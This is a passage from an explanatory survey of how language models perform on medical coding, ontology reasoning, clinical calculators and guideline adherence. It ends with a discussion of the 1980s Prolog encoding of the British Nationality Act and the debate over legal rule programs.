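The two columns for invented codes differ so much because models repeat real codes more than invented ones. Suppose a model codes 100 phrases. It uses 15 real codes for 85 of them, since "hypertension" and "pain" keep coming up, and invents a different code for each of the other 15. Invented codes are then 15% of the outputs but 50% of the distinct codes. Sonnet's figures with marked phrases imply that it used each real code about 4.6 times as often, on average, as each invented one. The first column measures the share of entries in a patient's record that would be nonsense, which is about 11–19% without retrieval.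 The second column gives rare and common codes the same weight, so it is a better guide to how well the model knows the list of codes. The 20–55% range in Born and colleagues' summary comes from the second column.

When the phrases were marked, Opus assigned the right code to 45.3% of them, Sonnet to 38.8% and GPT-5.2 to 29.8%. Subtracting the correct and invented codes leaves 41–56% of answers, which were real codes that did not match the key. This kind of error was also the most common at Mount Sinai, and it is harder to catch than an invented code.

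### What kinds of bad code the models produce

Invented codes are easy to filter. Between 96% and 99% of distinct invented codes broke SNOMED CT's rules for identifiers, usually because the check digit was wrong, and a program can detect that without the ontology. Random digits would pass the check more often than these codes did. The models may have partly memorized real codes, since a real code with one wrong digit always fails the check. Born and colleagues did not test this explanation.

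Without retrieval, 3.6–4.7% of the distinct codes were real but belonged to classes that SNOMED CT's editors had withdrawn. The model learned from a mixture of old and new papers, and the old ones don't show which codes were withdrawn later. Checking against the current release would catch these codes too, because it labels them as withdrawn.

The third kind is a code from the wrong edition. The models mixed codes from the international edition with codes from two to ten national or corporate extensions. Given marked phrases, Opus used some codes that belong to the British National Health Service and others that belong to Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Such codes have a valid form and a sensible meaning, but a hospital that uses another edition may not find the patients whose records contain them. Other coding software also mixes editions. Amazon's commercial coding service,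 which Born and colleagues ran for comparison, invented no codes but drew on 14 extensions, and 3.5% of its distinct codes were out of date.

GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests, instead of the SNOMED CT codes it was asked for. For "MCV", the average size of a patient's red blood cells, it sometimes gave the correct LOINC code and sometimes the one for maximum tumour size.

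Short abbreviations for blood tests led to the most invented codes in all three models, even though such abbreviations appear in almost every discharge summary. Born and colleagues found only a tiny correlation (−0.04) between how often a class occurs in discharge summaries and how often the models invented a code for it. This is compatible with the older studies' finding that models know common codes best, because Bombieri and colleagues counted how often a name and its code appear together on the web. A doctor who writes "MCV 88" doesn't add a SNOMED CT code, so a class can be very common in hospitals while its code is rare in the text that models learn from.

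### How far to trust these numbers

All the authors work for Emtelligent, which sells its own coding system, and they used that system to relabel the discharge summaries. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then removed 13% of the new labels as mistaken, irrelevant or at the wrong level of detail. The answer key combined the remaining new labels with the original ones, keeping the new label wherever the two overlapped. Emtelligent's system scored 92.0% precision and 87.8% recall against this key, and Born and colleagues say the comparison is unfair.

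The relabelling probably lowers the models' scores as well. In one blood test result, the label for "Creat" changed from "creatinine measurement" to "creatinine measurement, serum", so a model that gives the original code now counts as wrong. A fairer comparison is with KIRI, an open-source program that looks phrases up in a dictionary and won an earlier competition on these notes. It reached 77.3% precision and 77.9% recall without inventing any codes, although it had the advantage of training on the relabelled notes. With quoted phrases, the language models came within 5–9 points of KIRI's precision but found far fewer of the phrases.

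The rates of invented codes are much less exposed to this bias, because whether a code exists doesn't depend on who labelled the notes. But the rates do depend on the prompts. The prompt for whole notes told the model to write nine zeros if it was unsure, while the prompt for marked phrases gave no way to decline, which may have led the models to invent codes.

Stronger models have since replaced all three, and their rates may well be lower. In prompt tests by Born and colleagues, longer "thinking" before the answer reduced accuracy, which suggests that reasoning alone won't solve the problem. Longer thinking had helped models recall facts from Wikipedia, but a model can often work out a half-remembered fact about a person from related facts, and it has nothing similar from which to work out the digits of a code.

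### Why retrieval removed the invented codes but matched poorly

In the retrieval setting, a program turns each quoted phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this vector with those of the formal names in SNOMED CT and returns the five closest classes. The model only has to copy a code from this list, but Opus and Sonnet still invented a code once each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop".

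The model cannot choose a class that the search did not find. A laboratory report might contain "K 4.3", for which the class in the answer key is "Serum potassium measurement (procedure)". The search receives only the letter K and compares it with formal names, not with the synonyms and abbreviations that doctors use. If potassium is not among the five candidates, the model has to pick a wrong class or none. Precision with this search was 16–20%, down from around 70% when the same models quoted phrases and recalled the codes from memory.

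Born and colleagues tested one simple design, with the number of candidates fixed at five and no attempt to optimise the search, so their result is only weak evidence about retrieval in general. Matching what people type to SNOMED CT is difficult in any case. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* reports that only 15.1% of 54,986 real searches in a SNOMED CT browser matched the wording of any class. Some phrases have no class of their own. The best available match for "cold-induced tingling in fingers" is the broader class "paresthesia of finger", but an ordinary similarity search looks for phrases with the same meaning and doesn't account for which classes are broader. The paper's method, a search model trained on the is-a relations, found suitable broader classes more often than the standard methods did.

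Retrieval does better under other scoring methods. Born and colleagues also measured how well the stretches of text that a model assigns to each class overlap with those in the answer key, averaged over classes. Retrieval scored 11.7–14.6% on this measure, compared with 4.8–9.0% for quoted phrases. When they gave partial credit for classes with a similar meaning, retrieval rose to 41–45% and was the best setting for every model. But the partial credit favors retrieval because it relies on the same kind of vectors as the search, so a class whose vector is close to that of the right one will get a good score almost automatically.

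### A code is an arbitrary string

Cardiologists understand heart attacks, though most don't know that the SNOMED CT code for one is 22298006. One could therefore argue that tests of codes measure a kind of memory that has little to do with medicine. Language models are also poorly suited to recalling codes because they read text in short chunks. As Soroush and colleagues point out, these chunks split a medical code without regard to its structure.

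The models' errors support the objection. ICD-10 codes, unlike those in SNOMED CT, have some meaning built in. For example, J15 is bacterial pneumonia, and a further digit specifies the type. Of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes, 86.5% contained a run of at least three correct characters, and the model was most likely to go wrong after the first three. So it often got the general category right but not the detail. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) gives the example of "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", for which GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate". In the Gene Ontology, too, when better models gave a wrong code, its class name shared more words with the correct class name than weaker models' wrong answers did.

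The objection seems right as far as medical knowledge is concerned. A hospital still needs the exact code in a patient's record, but a lookup table can supply it once the model has named the class. The poor scores are therefore a reason to keep SNOMED CT's list of names and codes, but not much of a reason to keep its axioms, which are the expensive part. Whether a model could replace the axioms depends on how well it knows the relations between classes.

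### Asking which classes belong under which

*Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first papers to test this. Its test, OntoLAMA, draws on four ontologies that cover human diseases, genes, food and the general vocabulary of web pages. The model reads "x is a C" and has to decide whether "x is a D" follows. According to a reasoner, it follows in half of the pairs. The other half are false, some random and some deliberately hard, such as two diseases with the same parent. A second set of questions uses whole definitions, which a program translates from description logic into English phrases such as "meat that derives from some cattle".

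Without examples, all three models in the study did worse on these questions than on a standard test of everyday inference. They improved significantly when given a few examples. He and colleagues read the poor results without examples as a sign that the models had relatively little background knowledge of is-a relations. The improvement makes this less certain, because a few examples cannot supply the contents of a disease ontology. The examples may have helped the models use knowledge they already had, or simply shown what kind of answer was wanted. The models were also very small by today's standards.

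Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *OntoURL*, with 58,981 questions from 40 ontologies. Its 15 tasks range from recognising definitions to constructing parts of an ontology. They ran it on 20 open models with up to 72 billion weights. Four tasks bear directly on class relations. The table gives the range of scores over the 16 models in their main results and the score of the best model overall, Qwen2.5-72B, without examples.

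| Task | Range (%) | Qwen2.5-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a class that the ontology directly relates to another | 84.4–94.1 | 92.6 |
| Choose a class whose relation has to be inferred | 64.2–92.1 | 92.1 |
| Judge whether a description-logic statement is true | 51.1–68.9 | 68.4 |
| Write out a class hierarchy | 0.1–1.6 | 0.1 |

The first two rows support the idea that models contain an implicit ontology. The wrong options included parents, siblings and children of the right class, so a model could not just pick the only option that sounded related. The best model did almost as well on inferred relations as on stated ones. Small models' scores dropped more, in one case from 84.4% to 64.2%.

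The third row is much worse, given that random guessing would get about half of a balanced set of true-or-false questions right. In the fourth, the models had to write the hierarchy in a strict format, and without examples they often failed to produce anything a program could read. Examples helped only modestly, and the output still contained badly defined or made-up relations. A model that can pick the right parent from a list may still be unable to write the hierarchy down, much as the models in the earlier experiments on question formats could retrieve a fact in one format but not in another.

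If a model placed SNOMED CT's 378,000 classes with 93% accuracy, about 26,000 would be in the wrong position, and the model would have no shortlist to choose from. The comparison is rough because auditors have not established an overall error rate for SNOMED CT's written hierarchy. Newer and larger models would probably score higher than those in the study. The test provides little evidence about law, because only 2.1% of its questions come from legal ontologies, and there are only four of these, all rather small. The models did worse on the legal questions than on those about medicine or finance. Models with special training in law or medicine generally did worse than general-purpose ones, especially at reasoning.

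### When the answer key is doubtful

Unlike a medical code, which is right or wrong, the answer to a question about class relations depends on the ontology the researchers took it from. He and colleagues discuss at length the problem that a statement such as "every C is a D" may be true even if the ontology does not entail it, because its editors may not have added it yet. They therefore made the sensible assumption that two classes were separate if declaring them separate created no contradiction in the ontology and no third class belonged to both. One of their examples of a false statement is that a sunflower seed is a fruit that derives from the sunflower, but botanists do classify a sunflower "seed" in its shell as a fruit.

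The statements that count as true can be doubtful too. Zhang and colleagues illustrate inferred relations with a chain they attribute to the Plant Ontology: the testa is a kind of seed coat, a seed coat is a kind of seed, and a seed is a kind of plant embryo, so the testa is a kind of plant embryo. The inference is valid, but a seed coat is part of a seed, not a kind of seed, and the embryo is inside the seed. Auditors found the same confusion of is-a with part-of in SNOMED CT. A model that gave the botanically correct answer to a question like this would lose a point.

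Such cases are probably rare. Experts reviewed a large share of the OntoURL questions and judged over 95% of them correct. But if a few per cent of the answer key is wrong, a score of 93% may be close to the highest a well-informed model can reach, and the test can no longer distinguish a good model from an excellent one.

### Drawing conclusions from axioms in the prompt

A model that recalls the relations imperfectly might still reason well when given the axioms. *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (2024) found that models answered most is-a questions well when the ontology was in the prompt and was fairly small.

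Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, asked for more than the right answer. They took 350 conclusions that a reasoner can derive from SNOMED CT, and 70 each from a food ontology and an extended version of the Gene Ontology. The prompt contained the conclusion, the smallest set of axioms that entails it, and an equal number of irrelevant axioms on similar subjects. The model had to do three things in order:

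1. Extract the axioms that are needed.
2. Simplify each one to the part that matters.
3. Derive the conclusion step by step.

For example, to show that bacterial pneumonia is an inflammatory lung disease, a model would have to pick the four axioms given earlier out of eight, drop the unneeded half of each definition, and combine the rest in a valid order. A program checked every step.

The best of the eight models was OpenAI's o4-mini, a small, inexpensive reasoning model from 2025. When the prompt also listed the rules of inference, the axioms it chose on SNOMED CT matched the correct set almost perfectly (99.2%), and 93.5% of its derivations were fully correct. These figures leave out answers not in the required format. If those count as failures, about 78% of its derivations were correct. The open model Qwen3-32B got 72.1% of its properly formatted derivations right, and the weakest model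 got 6.6%.

Both leading models did well on long chains in which each class simply lies under the next, but badly on conclusions that require combining several attributes and definitions, even when no other class lies between the two being linked. One example is the step that places bacterial pneumonia under inflammatory lung disease. SNOMED CT depends on such steps, and an EL++ reasoner gets all of them right.

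Irrelevant axioms reduced accuracy more. In a separate series without the list of rules, Yang and colleagues raised the number of irrelevant axioms from one to twenty per relevant axiom, and the share of all answers with a fully correct derivation fell from about 74% to 35%. SNOMED CT has more than 350,000 axioms, so something has to select the relevant ones before a model can reason with them. A poor selection would cause the same trouble as the poor candidate lists in the coding experiment.

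Unlike a reasoner, a model can work with axioms in ordinary English. When Yang and colleagues replaced the formulas with sentences, o4-mini still picked out the relevant axioms with 96.0% agreement, compared with 99.5% for formulas. No program could check these derivations, because the steps were also in English. When the researchers then removed one to four of the necessary axioms, the model could usually tell that something was missing, scoring about 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But as more axioms were removed, it became up to 38% worse at identifying which of the remaining ones were relevant.

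## Clinical scores and guidelines applied by models

SNOMED CT leaves out the rules for judging how ill a patient is and which treatment to give. Doctors publish these rules as clinical scores and practice guidelines. A score is about as close as medicine comes to a statute, because it specifies exactly which facts count and for how much. Researchers can therefore check whether a model has applied it correctly to a particular patient.

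### A HEART score worked by hand

The HEART score estimates how likely a patient with chest pain is to have a heart attack or another serious cardiac event in the next few weeks. The letters stand for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each part gets 0, 1 or 2 points. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, discuss the case of a 47-year-old man in an emergency department:

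| Part | What the note says | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | 0 |
| ECG | Normal | 0 |
| Age | 47 (45 to 64 scores one) | 1 |
| Risk factors | Diabetes, high blood pressure, takes atorvastatin (three or more score two) | 2 |
| Troponin | More than three times the upper limit | 2 |
| Total | | 5 |

To get this total, a model must first have learned the rule. If it had learned to give one point per risk factor, it would arrive at 6. But a correct total doesn't prove that it has learned the whole rule. Patients with known atherosclerotic disease (narrowed arteries) get two points for risk factors even if they have no others. A model that hadn't learned this would still score this man correctly, because he has no such disease.

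The model also has to extract the facts from the note, which doesn't mention high cholesterol, only atorvastatin, a drug that lowers it. The small model that Zhong and colleagues used for this step didn't infer high cholesterol from the prescription, so it counted two risk factors and produced a score of 4. The answer key counts this as an error, but the evidence for that may be too weak. American guidelines recommend a statin such as atorvastatin for most people with diabetes from the age of 40, largely regardless of their cholesterol, so the prescription doesn't show that this man's was high. Either total would put him in the moderate-risk band.

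The arithmetic is simple here, but other scores involve logarithms and powers. A rule program can apply the rule and do the arithmetic, but somebody still has to extract the facts.

### Scores on MedCalc-Bench

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of task with 1,047 questions covering 55 calculators. Of these, 19 add up points, as the HEART score does, and 36 use equations. Each question comes with a patient note, on average about 530 words long. A model has to get points and dates exactly right and other numbers to within 5%.

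GPT-4, the best of the eight models, got 20.8% right when it had to answer immediately and 37.9% when it could work step by step. It reached 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example of the same calculator for another patient, showing how the rule works. On physical measurements, working in steps added 36.7 percentage points and the example only 6.3 more. On diagnostic scores, steps added 8.3 points and the example another 25. Apparently, GPT-4 could supply the physical formulas but needed intermediate steps to calculate with them, and it couldn't supply many of the diagnostic rules.

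These results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because many of the answers in the key were wrong. To make the key, GPT-4 had extracted the facts from the notes, medical professionals had checked them, and scripts had computed the scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute every answer without seeing the original, and in most cases accepted a new answer only if at least four copies agreed. By this measure, at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. In one case GPT-4 seems to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin. Another question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

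Doctors then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. Four leading models of early 2026, with web search and code execution, scored 62.5–69.4% against the original key and 16–23 points higher against the corrected one. A language model produced most of the corrections, so the new key may favour models that share Gemini's mistakes. However, the doctors' answers make it unlikely that this explains much of the increase.

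Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 scripts with their clinical sources and found more than 20 errors, including one in how the HEART score treats atherosclerotic disease. In another script, a programmer had typed "liver_diease", so no patient with liver disease got points for it in a widely used index of chronic illness. Krohn-Grimberghe could find this error by reading the code, and correcting one word fixed the score for all those patients.

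### What changes when the model has the rule

Krohn-Grimberghe also added each calculator's specification to the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember it. To isolate the rule in another way, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write all 55 calculators as Python programs, then tested the programs with the correct facts from the answer key. GPT-5.5 wrote one set of programs from memory. For the other, the system looked up the rules online, and GPT-5.5 could repair each program after trying it on eight training examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the versions of the test differ.

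| Model | Rule from memory | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 working in steps (Khandekar and colleagues) | 37.9 | 50.9 |
| GLM-4.6V (Krohn-Grimberghe) | 51.9 | 81.5 |
| GLM-4.7, on a quarter of the questions (Krohn-Grimberghe) | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| Programs written by GPT-5.5 (Zhong and colleagues) | 74.5 | 94.9 |

The differences probably overstate how much the models had forgotten. Some scores exist in several versions, such as the MELD score for liver disease and its successor MELD 3.0, and a model that recalls a valid version other than the one in the answer key is marked wrong. A specification states which version to use and how to round. The eight training examples could have taught GPT-5.5 the same conventions, and Zhong and colleagues did not test the lookup and the repairs separately. Hospitals also have to settle on these conventions, though, because patients' scores are not comparable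 if their doctors use different versions of MELD.

With the rule, a strong model gets nearly everything right. Krohn-Grimberghe gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had still failed to GPT-5.2, which could also search the web and run code. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. If it can also solve every question GLM-4.6V solved, its overall accuracy would be about 95%. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of the 58 remaining failures to the model and 19 to the answer key or the marking, and left 10 undecided.

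In Zhong and colleagues' full system, a small model extracts the facts and programs written by GPT-5.5 compute the answers. It got 86.7% right on a corrected version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing and running its own code, had reached 86.2%. In 80 of the system's 146 errors, the small model had extracted a wrong fact. In the other 66, the facts were right, but the program was wrong or its answer did not follow the answer key's conventions. One program, for example, searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it matched the "cortisone" in "hydrocortisone" and converted the dose for the wrong steroid.

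A model can also reach the correct total despite making a mistake. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues cleaned the test and marked the choice of formula, the extracted facts and the arithmetic separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under this marking, according to Krohn-Grimberghe's survey of published results.

### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning

Most medical questions can't be answered with a formula. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) covers a wider range of errors. It defines a medical hallucination as an output that is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could change a decision about a patient. It compares seven general-purpose models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3%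 for the medical ones. Having the models work step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of answers without a hallucination from 87.6% to over 97%.

Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than missing knowledge. On this evidence, adding medical facts to a model would prevent only a minority of its remaining errors. But the two causes can be hard to separate. Working in steps can also help a model recall facts, so some of the gain from it may come from better recall. And if a model gets the order of events in a disease wrong, a reader can't always tell whether it reasoned badly or never knew how the disease progresses.

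The tasks don't all measure medical competence either. Three test reasoning, for example whether a model notices that none of the offered answers is correct. In the other four, the model matches research papers with their titles or web addresses, which mostly involves recalling arbitrary strings, like the SNOMED CT codes that models tend to invent.

### Following a guideline in conversation

A guideline leaves more to judgement than a score does. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations for *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and had a language model write a doctor-patient conversation for each one.

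In the detection task, a model reads the conversation and must identify the recommendation and name the guideline it comes from. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the doctor applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. Another language model then judges whether the reply is consistent with the recommendation. The table shows the percentage of successes.

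| Model | Finds the recommendation | Names the guideline | Follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 | 8.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 4.2 | 37.3 |
| Huatuo-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3 | 3.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that there is a large gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. But the first column is weak evidence of knowledge, because the doctor in the conversation has already applied the recommendation and the model only has to spot it. Part of the gap may therefore come from models failing to recall the recommendations. On 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could kill or seriously harm a patient within hours or days, GPT-5's adherence was slightly lower still, at 61.3%.

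Some of the failures may not be medical errors. The model gets only one reply, and a careful doctor might use it to ask another question. Countries also differ in their thresholds, approved drugs and care pathways. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions. A German patient could then get advice that is correct in the United States but not in Germany. The publisher of a rule program can label each rule with the country where it applies, but it is hard to establish where a rule in a model's weights came from, and even GPT-5 named the right guideline less than a third of the time.

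### When the guideline changes

GPT-4o sometimes followed guidelines that appeared after its release in May 2024, although a model can't learn about later changes from its training data. Tan and colleagues looked at 20 such cases to find out why. Some new guidelines repeated old advice, such as an annual flu vaccination for nearly everyone over six months of age. Other recommendations were already in the earlier literature or required little more than tact. In one case, the guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for an eye cancer, and the judge was too lenient in accepting GPT-4o's general mention of "immunotherapy" because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. A high score on a recent guideline is therefore poor evidence that a model is up to date, unless the test concentrates on what changed.

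In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of guidelines and extracted 1,709 revised recommendations. In the main experiment, they gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline, so the task did not require recall or retrieval.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6% and incorporated the revision in full in 77.9%. The figures for the small model Qwen3-4B were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%. When new advice replaced the old outright, Qwen3-4B incorporated only 41.1% of revisions in full.

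Full incorporation is a strict standard, because an answer that leaves out one qualifier fails it. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, 61 of which were also clinically incorrect. Sol's second figure is therefore the better guide to possible harm, and by that measure about 8% of its answers were wrong with the new evidence in the prompt. GPT-5 extracted the revisions and marked most of the answers, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the test.

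Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share with the full revision hardly changed. The old advice was in the prompt and perhaps also in the weights, so the experiment cannot show whether the outdated content came from the prompt or the weights. A rule program, by contrast, stops applying an old rule once an editor deletes it.

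### Whether medical training helps

Medical models, which are trained further on research papers, exam questions or clinical text, have so far mostly applied medical rules worse than general models. If that training had put a medical ontology into the weights, they should have done better than general models of similar size. On MedCalc-Bench in 2024, the medical model MEDITRON got 26.3% right with a worked example, while the general Llama 3 of the same size got 39.5%. General models also did better in *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of 38 models, where GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, higher than every medical model. Specialised models had also generally done worse on questions about class relations.

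Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of medical training, because the models differ in other ways too. The leading general models are much larger than the medical ones, and MEDITRON had no training in following instructions. On *LiveMedBench*, Google's medical model MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% scored by the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. *LiveMedBench* interprets this as a sign that specialist training makes small models more efficient, though it is hard to conclude much from scores this low.

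Baichuan-M2 is a somewhat fairer comparison. It has the same number of weights as Qwen3-32B, and its developers built it from an older model in the same family. It followed guidelines slightly more often than Qwen3-32B (49.3% against 45.9%) but was much worse at identifying them (71.1% against 84.8%). Its medical training may have improved how it conducts a consultation more than its knowledge of guidelines.

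The best evidence for specialist training comes from models that practised the task itself. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion weights achieved the best results at the time on MedCalc-Bench after reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. It also did best on a new test with over 700 calculation tasks. Zhong and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on the 55 calculators and got 69.5%, compared with 62.7% for the same model with only a worked example. The same model scored 86.7% when it only extracted the facts and a program applied the rules. Training can improve how a model applies particular rules, but a medical ontology would also have to cover the rules that nobody included in the training.

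A model trained on a task also learns the errors in its answer key. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of one small model in the same way, except that one learned from the original MedCalc-Bench answers and the other from the recomputed ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 questions that the doctors had worked out. After training, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%. Finding out which rules the first copy learned wrongly would require testing it on each calculator with many patients, whereas the misspelled liver disease was visible in a single line of code.

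In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised commercial tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives Gemini's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam as 97.4%, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the objections that the general models may have seen the exam questions in training and that AI models did part of the marking. The study's strongest evidence is probably a test on 100 questions from practising doctors, in which physicians compared the answers without knowing which system had written them and preferred the general models.

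*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion the same month. American doctors compared answers to questions from their own specialties, also without knowing the source, and rated OpenEvidence as more accurate, more complete and better sourced than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence helped to develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors, although none of the authors works for the company. OpenEvidence also supplies references with its answers, so the doctors may have been rating what it can look up as much as what its weights contain.

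## British nationality law, written as logic and given to language models

Most clinical scores fit on a page, but a statute can run to dozens of pages, with definitions in one part, rules in another and exceptions scattered through both. The British Nationality Act 1981 is a useful example because computer scientists turned most of it into a program in 1983, and a company tested language models on two of its requirements in 2026.

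### Citizenship by birth as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a version of the Act written in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. The researchers wrote it at Imperial College London, in the logician Robert Kowalski's group. They chose the Act because it was fairly self-contained and so new that no case law had yet complicated it.

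Section 1(1) covered anyone born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect. As the law then stood, such a person was a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the country. In a simplified notation, where ← means "if" and a comma means "and", this becomes three rules:

1. acquires(x, d) ← bornInUK(x), birthDate(x, d), d ≥ 1 January 1983, qualifyingParent(x, d)
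2. qualifyingParent(x, d) ← parent(z, x), citizen(z, d)
3. qualifyingParent(x, d) ← parent(z, x), settled(z, d)

Prolog works backwards, from the conclusion to its conditions. In Sergot and colleagues' example, a user wants to know whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984:

- Rule 1 needs the place and date of birth. The program asks for them, and the user answers that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983.
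- This is after 1 January 1983, so the remaining condition is a qualifying parent. The user names William as the father.
- By rule 2, William qualifies if he was a citizen on the day of Peter's birth. William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot apply to him.
- Section 11 covers people who, just before the Act took effect, held the older citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right to live in the UK. William meets both conditions, so he became a British citizen on 1 January 1983.
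- Peter therefore acquired citizenship at birth. The user confirms that he is alive and has neither renounced nor lost it, and the program answers yes.

The user can type "why" to see which rule prompted a question, or "how" to see the derivation of the answer.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the British Nationality Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. This produced about 500 rules, and the team got about 150 of them running on a small computer. Cyc took four decades, partly because its builders had to work out common knowledge that nobody writes down. Sergot and colleagues point out that this problem hardly arises with a statute, since lawmakers have already put the knowledge in writing.

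The translation still took much trial and error. The first version of rule 1 concluded only that a person was a citizen. Section 1(3) turned out to depend on whether someone was already a citizen under one of the earlier subsections, so the program also had to record the date and the section. Later parts of the Act counted a man as the father of his legitimate children only, but allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married. Whether William was Peter's legal parent could therefore depend on the date, and Sadri had to change every rule that mentioned parents. With hundreds of rules in place, whether a change was easy depended largely on luck.

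### What the program concludes when it doesn't know

Section 11 has exceptions, so the program also has to establish that none of them applies to William. It does this by negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true if every attempt to prove Q fails. If the program cannot show that an exception applies to William, it assumes that none does.

Treating a statement as false because the program can't prove it is safe only if the program has all the relevant facts and rules, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. The reasoner for SNOMED CT does not make this assumption. If no axiom connects a disease with a virus, the reasoner leaves open whether a virus causes it.

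The assumption gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), the law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious translation is that the baby is a citizen if the program cannot show that the baby has no qualifying parent. Suppose that nobody knows who the parents are:

- The program tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails.
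- By negation as failure, it concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent.
- It has now "shown the contrary", so it refuses citizenship.

This is the opposite of what the Act intends. The outer negation can mean "the program failed to prove", but the inner one has to mean "is really false". Sergot and colleagues got around the problem by having the program reject the baby's claim only if the user has identified both parents and confirmed that neither was a citizen or settled in the UK. They called this reasonable for most practical purposes, though not entirely satisfactory.

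Writing this rule as logic also revealed a gap in the law. If the parents turn up years later and neither qualifies, the basis for the child's citizenship disappears, but the Act did not provide for this situation. A careful lawyer could have noticed the gap too, but anyone writing the program has to decide what it does when the new facts arrive.

Other passages required long translations. One refers to a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". The team had to work out which conditions the drafters meant and write a second set of rules for people who had died.

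### Open texture and the case against rule programs

The Act also uses terms it does not define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program treats such a condition as met and includes it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character".

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates, so somebody has to decide. Even a term that seems precise can have borderline cases like this.

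Philip Leith was the program's fiercest critic. *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (Leith, 1986) argues that clear legal rules are a fiction, because the sources of law support different interpretations, have unstated exceptions and leave judges latitude. On this view, open texture affects legal rules generally, not just a few vague words that a programmer can set aside. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) looks back on the dispute and blames Hart for the "simplistic rule-oriented view of law" that made lawyers receptive to such programs. This is a little harsh on Hart, whose idea of open texture is the best-known argument against applying rules mechanically.

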